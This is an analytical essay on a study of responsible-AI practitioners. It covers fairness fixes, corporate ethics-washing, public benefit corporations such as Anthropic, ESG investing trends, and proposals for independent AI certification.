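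### Fixes that fit the company

Effort also affects which technical fixes spread. In-processing changes how a model learns, for example by penalizing it during training when it makes more mistakes about one group than another. Post-processing leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its outputs, for example by changing the score an applicant needs for approval.

P12 said post-processing is much easier to scale because it doesn't require coordination with large numbers of teams. To change how a model is trained, an RAI team may need the developers to alter their code, retrain the model and repeat their tests. With post-processing, the team can often adjust the model's outputs instead, and may be able to reuse the method for other products.

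Adjusting the outputs is convenient, but it leaves the original problem in the data or the model. Deng and colleagues found that existing RAI tools already focus too much on outputs and offer little help with earlier work, such as labelling data or deciding what a model should predict. Setting a different approval score for each group may also conflict with laws that restrict the use of data on sex or race.

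Wang and colleagues recommend that researchers look for other methods that fit companies' engineering systems as easily as post-processing does. Holstein and colleagues had already argued in *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2018), after interviewing 35 practitioners and surveying 267, that the designers of fairness tools needed to understand what practitioners were struggling with. Researchers can only gain that understanding if companies let them see how their systems work, so Wang and colleagues also ask companies to be more open about their internal processes and constraints.

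Wang and colleagues similarly recommend more research that connects legal rules to particular RAI methods. P12 had more productive conversations with the company's lawyers after reading such research. Wang and colleagues would also like companies to tell each other which methods they have found to be lawful. Companies may be reluctant, because describing a method publicly gives regulators and plaintiffs a chance to challenge it.

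## Ethics-washing and proposals to change corporate incentives

Several of these motivators reward a company for looking responsible, which is usually cheaper than being responsible. Wang and colleagues concluded that companies often have more incentive to engage in ethics-washing than to do substantive RAI work. Ethics-washing means claiming or displaying ethical conduct to benefit a company's reputation without changing its practices to match.

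### Telling pretence from failure

A lender that advertises its loan model as fair when nobody has tested it is ethics-washing. In symbolic compliance, a company responds to a law by adopting the procedures the law seems to require without changing the conduct that lawmakers wanted to change. For example, if a law required lenders to review their models for bias, a lender could set up a committee that meets every month but never changes a model. A lender that spends a year trying to close a gap in approval rates and fails is doing neither, although its rejected applicants are no better off.

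Symbolic compliance can protect a company in court. Deng and colleagues describe Lauren Edelman's research on American employers, who responded to antidiscrimination law by building up professional human resources departments and formal procedures. Courts treated these as evidence of diligence even where the employer's practices had not changed. Ari Waldman later observed the same pattern in privacy. Deng and colleagues suspect it is starting in responsible AI, now that many companies have committees and review forms. They would ask regulators to focus less on long reports and more on whether a company can show what it did about the risks it found.

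In several of the studies that Deng and colleagues read, practitioners feared that their own work was turning into box-ticking because they had too little time and too few staff. From outside, their reviews might look the same as ones done for show, so an empty review doesn't prove that a company is cynical.

Ethics-washing is hard to punish because, as P8 complained, nobody agrees on how much responsible AI work is enough, so nobody can show that a company does too little. If a critic calls a bias test inadequate, the company can reply that it met its own standard. Customers, journalists and competitors can then judge the company only by its own statements.

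P8 also gave a reason to tolerate some ethics-washing: "The performative-ness of it actually does open space for more performance of it." Wang and colleagues take this to mean that a show of ethics can lead to substantive action, and say P10 made a similar point. The quotation is ambiguous, since "more performance" could just mean more show. But the idea is plausible, because an employee can remind executives of what they said in public. This works only if the executives will listen to that employee and would be embarrassed not to follow through.

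Wang and colleagues add that performance leads to real work only if companies gain nothing from empty statements and do not suffer unduly for publicizing honest attempts that fail. These requirements are in tension, so journalists need to know what a company actually did. Forgiving every failure would protect companies that never tried, and forgiving none would encourage the silence that P12 described.

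### Journalists, experts and whistleblowers

Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that RAI experts work with journalists to assess companies' claims. An expert might notice, for example, that a lender had published its model's overall accuracy but never compared accuracy between groups. They also want measures that draw on feedback from people and connect to concrete harms, because such measures are harder to use for ethics-washing. A social media company could report what happened to users whose posts it wrongly hid, instead of only that a fairness score improved. The company might still choose which users to ask, so an outsider would have to check the sample.

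Deng and colleagues write that the paper, like a 2024 study by Ryan and colleagues, suggests whistleblower programs through which practitioners could raise concerns externally when internal channels fail. This seems to be a mistake, since the recommendations of Wang and colleagues contain no such proposal. But whistleblowers would fill a gap in the paper's recommendation, because experts and journalists can't assess work they never see. Unlike experts, who interpret information that is already public, whistleblowers supply information from inside the company and may lose their jobs for it. Deng and colleagues say it remains an open question how nonprofits or journalists could support them.

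### Ownership, funding and the economy

Better information would help outsiders judge companies, but it wouldn't change what the companies' owners want. Participants P7 and P14 thought nonprofits were better places than for-profit companies to prioritize RAI. One participant's employer was a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose legal charter also commits it to a stated public benefit. PBC status is separate from "B Corp" certification, which the nonprofit B Lab gives to companies that meet its social and environmental standards.

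A company can also seek other funding without changing its legal form. P1 and P7, who worked at companies with fewer than 100 staff, said grants had paid for longer investigations of fairness. Such grants would make little difference to a large bank, and even a small company has to decide what to do when the grant ends.

P9 and P15, who worked at companies with more than 50,000 staff, said established companies had room for maintenance and social impact that smaller ones lacked. P7 thought startups had more freedom when they weren't raising capital, because they "don't have to appease investors or expectations of profit" to the same degree.

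Support for RAI also tends to rise and fall with the economy. Three participants talked about the downturn at the time of the interviews, when companies paused hiring and, as P5 put it, people had "more on their plate". Five said that resources were easier to get when the market was good. Wang and colleagues suggest that venture capitalists could even this out by supporting RAI in bad years as well as good ones. But venture capitalists raise their own money from investors, and may be short of it in the same years.

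Investors may also not know which companies to support. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, 73% of whom agreed that companies with stronger RAI practices were likely to be more financially successful. Only 27% felt they had in-house expertise on the subject, and 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. An investor without that expertise could require a startup to have an RAI policy but would struggle to tell whether the startup followed it.

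Four participants had borrowed from environmental programs. P4 tied RAI to executives' existing environmental promises, because sustainability had "the most traction right now". Wang and colleagues explain that carbon reporting and environmental impact assessments gave environmental experts a recognized role in companies, with authority over some trade-offs. RAI staff could ask for a similar role. The comparison is limited because companies can report carbon in tonnes but have no similar unit for unfairness.

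Wang and colleagues' larger proposal is to change what shareholders reward. PBC status and ESG ratings, which judge companies on environmental, social and governance criteria, both give shareholders a way to value more than immediate profit. They would make the requirements for both strict enough to exclude insincere companies. They would also consider tax incentives, so that companies gain more than a better reputation.

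Wang, Datta and Dickerson acknowledge that companies could use either new legal forms or tax benefits for ethics-washing. They also cite earlier research on why the advantages of new legal forms, such as attracting capital and signalling quality, may not materialize. Tax benefits would help companies pay for real responsible AI work, but they would also give companies that only pretend to do it a reason to apply. The tax authority would then have to decide how much responsible AI work is enough to qualify.

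### Public benefit corporations since 2023

The PBC has since become an important legal form in AI. OpenAI and Anthropic are both PBCs, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), while the PBCs already on the stock market, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, are much smaller. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) reports that Anthropic is set to become the most valuable PBC.

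The status requires Anthropic to balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The company describes this requirement in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October to sell shares to the public.

A duty to balance these interests lets directors give up some profit but doesn't specify how much. The purpose is also so broad that a company could pursue it sincerely by trying to prevent catastrophes and still spend little on the fairness of its ordinary products. Experts who spoke to ABC News said Anthropic had wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, said the real test would come when the public benefit became costly.

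The legal form could matter most when someone offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used the example of Twitter. Elon Musk offered so much more than advisers thought Twitter was worth that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had believed he was the wrong owner. The directors of a PBC could have considered factors other than price.

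Anthropic has other protections besides its PBC status. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake, generally elects and removes a majority of the board. The founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Ordinary shareholders will thus have equally little power to make the company put profit first or to hold it to its mission. These voting rules probably matter more than PBC status, and another company could become a PBC without adopting any of them.

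### ESG investing since 2023

ESG investing has weakened since the interviews, though it has recovered a little this year. In the third quarter of 2023, when Wang was conducting the interviews, investors put $13.7 billion more into sustainable funds worldwide than they withdrew, according to *Global Sustainable Fund Flows* (2023), a quarterly review by the investment research company Morningstar. In the second half of 2025, they withdrew about $82 billion more than they put in. Morningstar's review for late 2025 attributes much of this to large British institutions that moved their money into custom-made ESG portfolios, so not all of it left ESG investing.

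Sustainable funds had modest inflows again in the first half of 2026, but Morningstar (2026) still lists political opposition, changing regulation and mixed performance as pressures on investors. In the second quarter, US sustainable funds took in more money than investors withdrew for the first time in nearly four years, so American investors were already pulling out when P4 recommended connecting RAI to sustainability. ESG Today's *U.S. Sustainable Fund Flows Turn Positive for First Time Since 2022* (2026) attributes the recovery partly to demand for electricity infrastructure and the energy transition, and money invested for those reasons gives a company no incentive to test its models for bias.

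The latest European figures also raise a doubt about stricter requirements. EU rules distinguish "Article 8" funds, which promote environmental or social characteristics, from "Article 9" funds, which must have sustainable investment as their objective. Investment Week's *SFDR Article 8 inflows halve as investors take ‘more nuanced approach’* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, Article 8 funds took in €41.9 billion, half as much as before, while Article 9 funds had net outflows. One quarter is weak evidence, and the funds differ in other ways, but the proposal would have a problem if investors preferred the looser standard.

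### What certification would have to prove

Someone would also need to check that companies met any stricter requirements. In a paper published by the Digital Trust Council in July 2026, Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue for independent certification of AI systems. They draw on the economist George Akerlof's 1970 account of a "market for lemons", in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, so they discount every seller's claims equally.

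Suppose buyers would pay $100 for hiring software if they knew the seller had tested it for bias, and $80 if they knew the seller hadn't. If half the sellers test but buyers can't tell which, buyers might pay any seller $90. If testing costs $15 per sale, a seller who tests keeps $75 before other costs, while one who doesn't keeps $90. Sellers who test therefore have a reason to stop, and once they all do, the price falls to $80. With a reliable certificate, a seller who tests could charge $100 and keep $85, while one who doesn't would keep $80. Testing would then be more profitable, as long as the certificate cost less than $5 per sale.

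The example assumes that buyers will pay more for fair software. Papakonstantinou and colleagues admit that many may not, and want certification to count in procurement, insurance pricing and investors' due diligence. They point to SOC 2, a voluntary audit of how securely a company handles customer data, which became nearly compulsory because large corporate buyers demanded it. But those buyers had their own data to protect, whereas biased hiring software mainly harms applicants rather than the companies that buy it.

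Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten existing instruments, including the EU's AI Act and several standards, and found that none required evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. Most check whether a company has the right processes. They argue that a useful certificate would have to cover how a system performs in actual use, including the policies and people around it, and would require evidence of benefit as well as of avoided harm. Companies' results would have to be comparable and easy for buyers to use. The certifier would have to be independent of the AI industry and keep checking after launch. For hiring software, a certifier might have to find out whether qualified applicants from different groups were getting jobs, which is much harder than confirming that the seller ran a bias test.

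They respond to the objection that companies can't yet measure all this by saying that leading AI companies already keep test results, monitoring logs and incident records. A basic certificate could rely on these, and higher levels could require stronger evidence of good outcomes. But the basic certificate would then be based largely on the kind of evidence they consider inadequate, and a company could still advertise it. They model these levels on LEED, a rating system for green buildings, which Wang and colleagues mention as a scheme that research has shown to be susceptible to ethics-washing.

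Government involvement might help. In June 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a law creating a pilot program in which independent organizations assess whether AI systems meet objectives set by the state. Lawmakers would then have to state publicly what standard is sufficient, and voters could object to it.

### The objection to working within the profit motive

Most of these proposals leave companies pursuing profit and aim to make responsible conduct profitable. The most serious objection is that this may strengthen the system that leads companies to neglect responsible AI. Wang and colleagues raise this objection themselves, quoting the writer Audre Lorde's line that "the master's tools will never dismantle the master's house". They concede that their suggestions may be "more of a patch than a treatment for the source problem". They also say that none of them is personally exposed to some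 of AI's worst effects, which may make it easier for them to write about gradual improvements.

Some evidence supports the objection. Practitioners warned that arguments from profit tend to produce surface-level compliance, and Deng and colleagues cite studies in which companies adopted fairness tools mainly for public relations, or followed ethical practices only where these suited the business. P5, who defended compromise as better than being ignored, admitted that "you're never going to reach the radical thing that you want to reach".

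Wang and colleagues reply that radical change takes time, and that it is worth making companies prioritize RAI now as long as this does not detract from larger reforms. This is a good reply about the immediate benefits, because a borrower who gets a fair decision this year is better off even if the lender fixed its model only to make money.

However, one of the motivators in their study seems not to meet their condition. P8 described companies doing voluntary RAI work to head off stricter laws. If this work succeeds, it displaces a larger reform, as intended. A grant for a fairness project doesn't carry this risk. Their reply therefore works for only some motivators, and a practitioner who uses one should ask whether the company will later cite the resulting work as a reason it should not be regulated.

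The paper leaves out collective action by workers because no participant raised it. Such action might depend less on the profit motive, since employees who organize can demand things that make no business sense to their managers. Profit may still play a part in whether they succeed. Wang and colleagues cite research suggesting that protests and press coverage can be particularly effective when they affect a company's share price.
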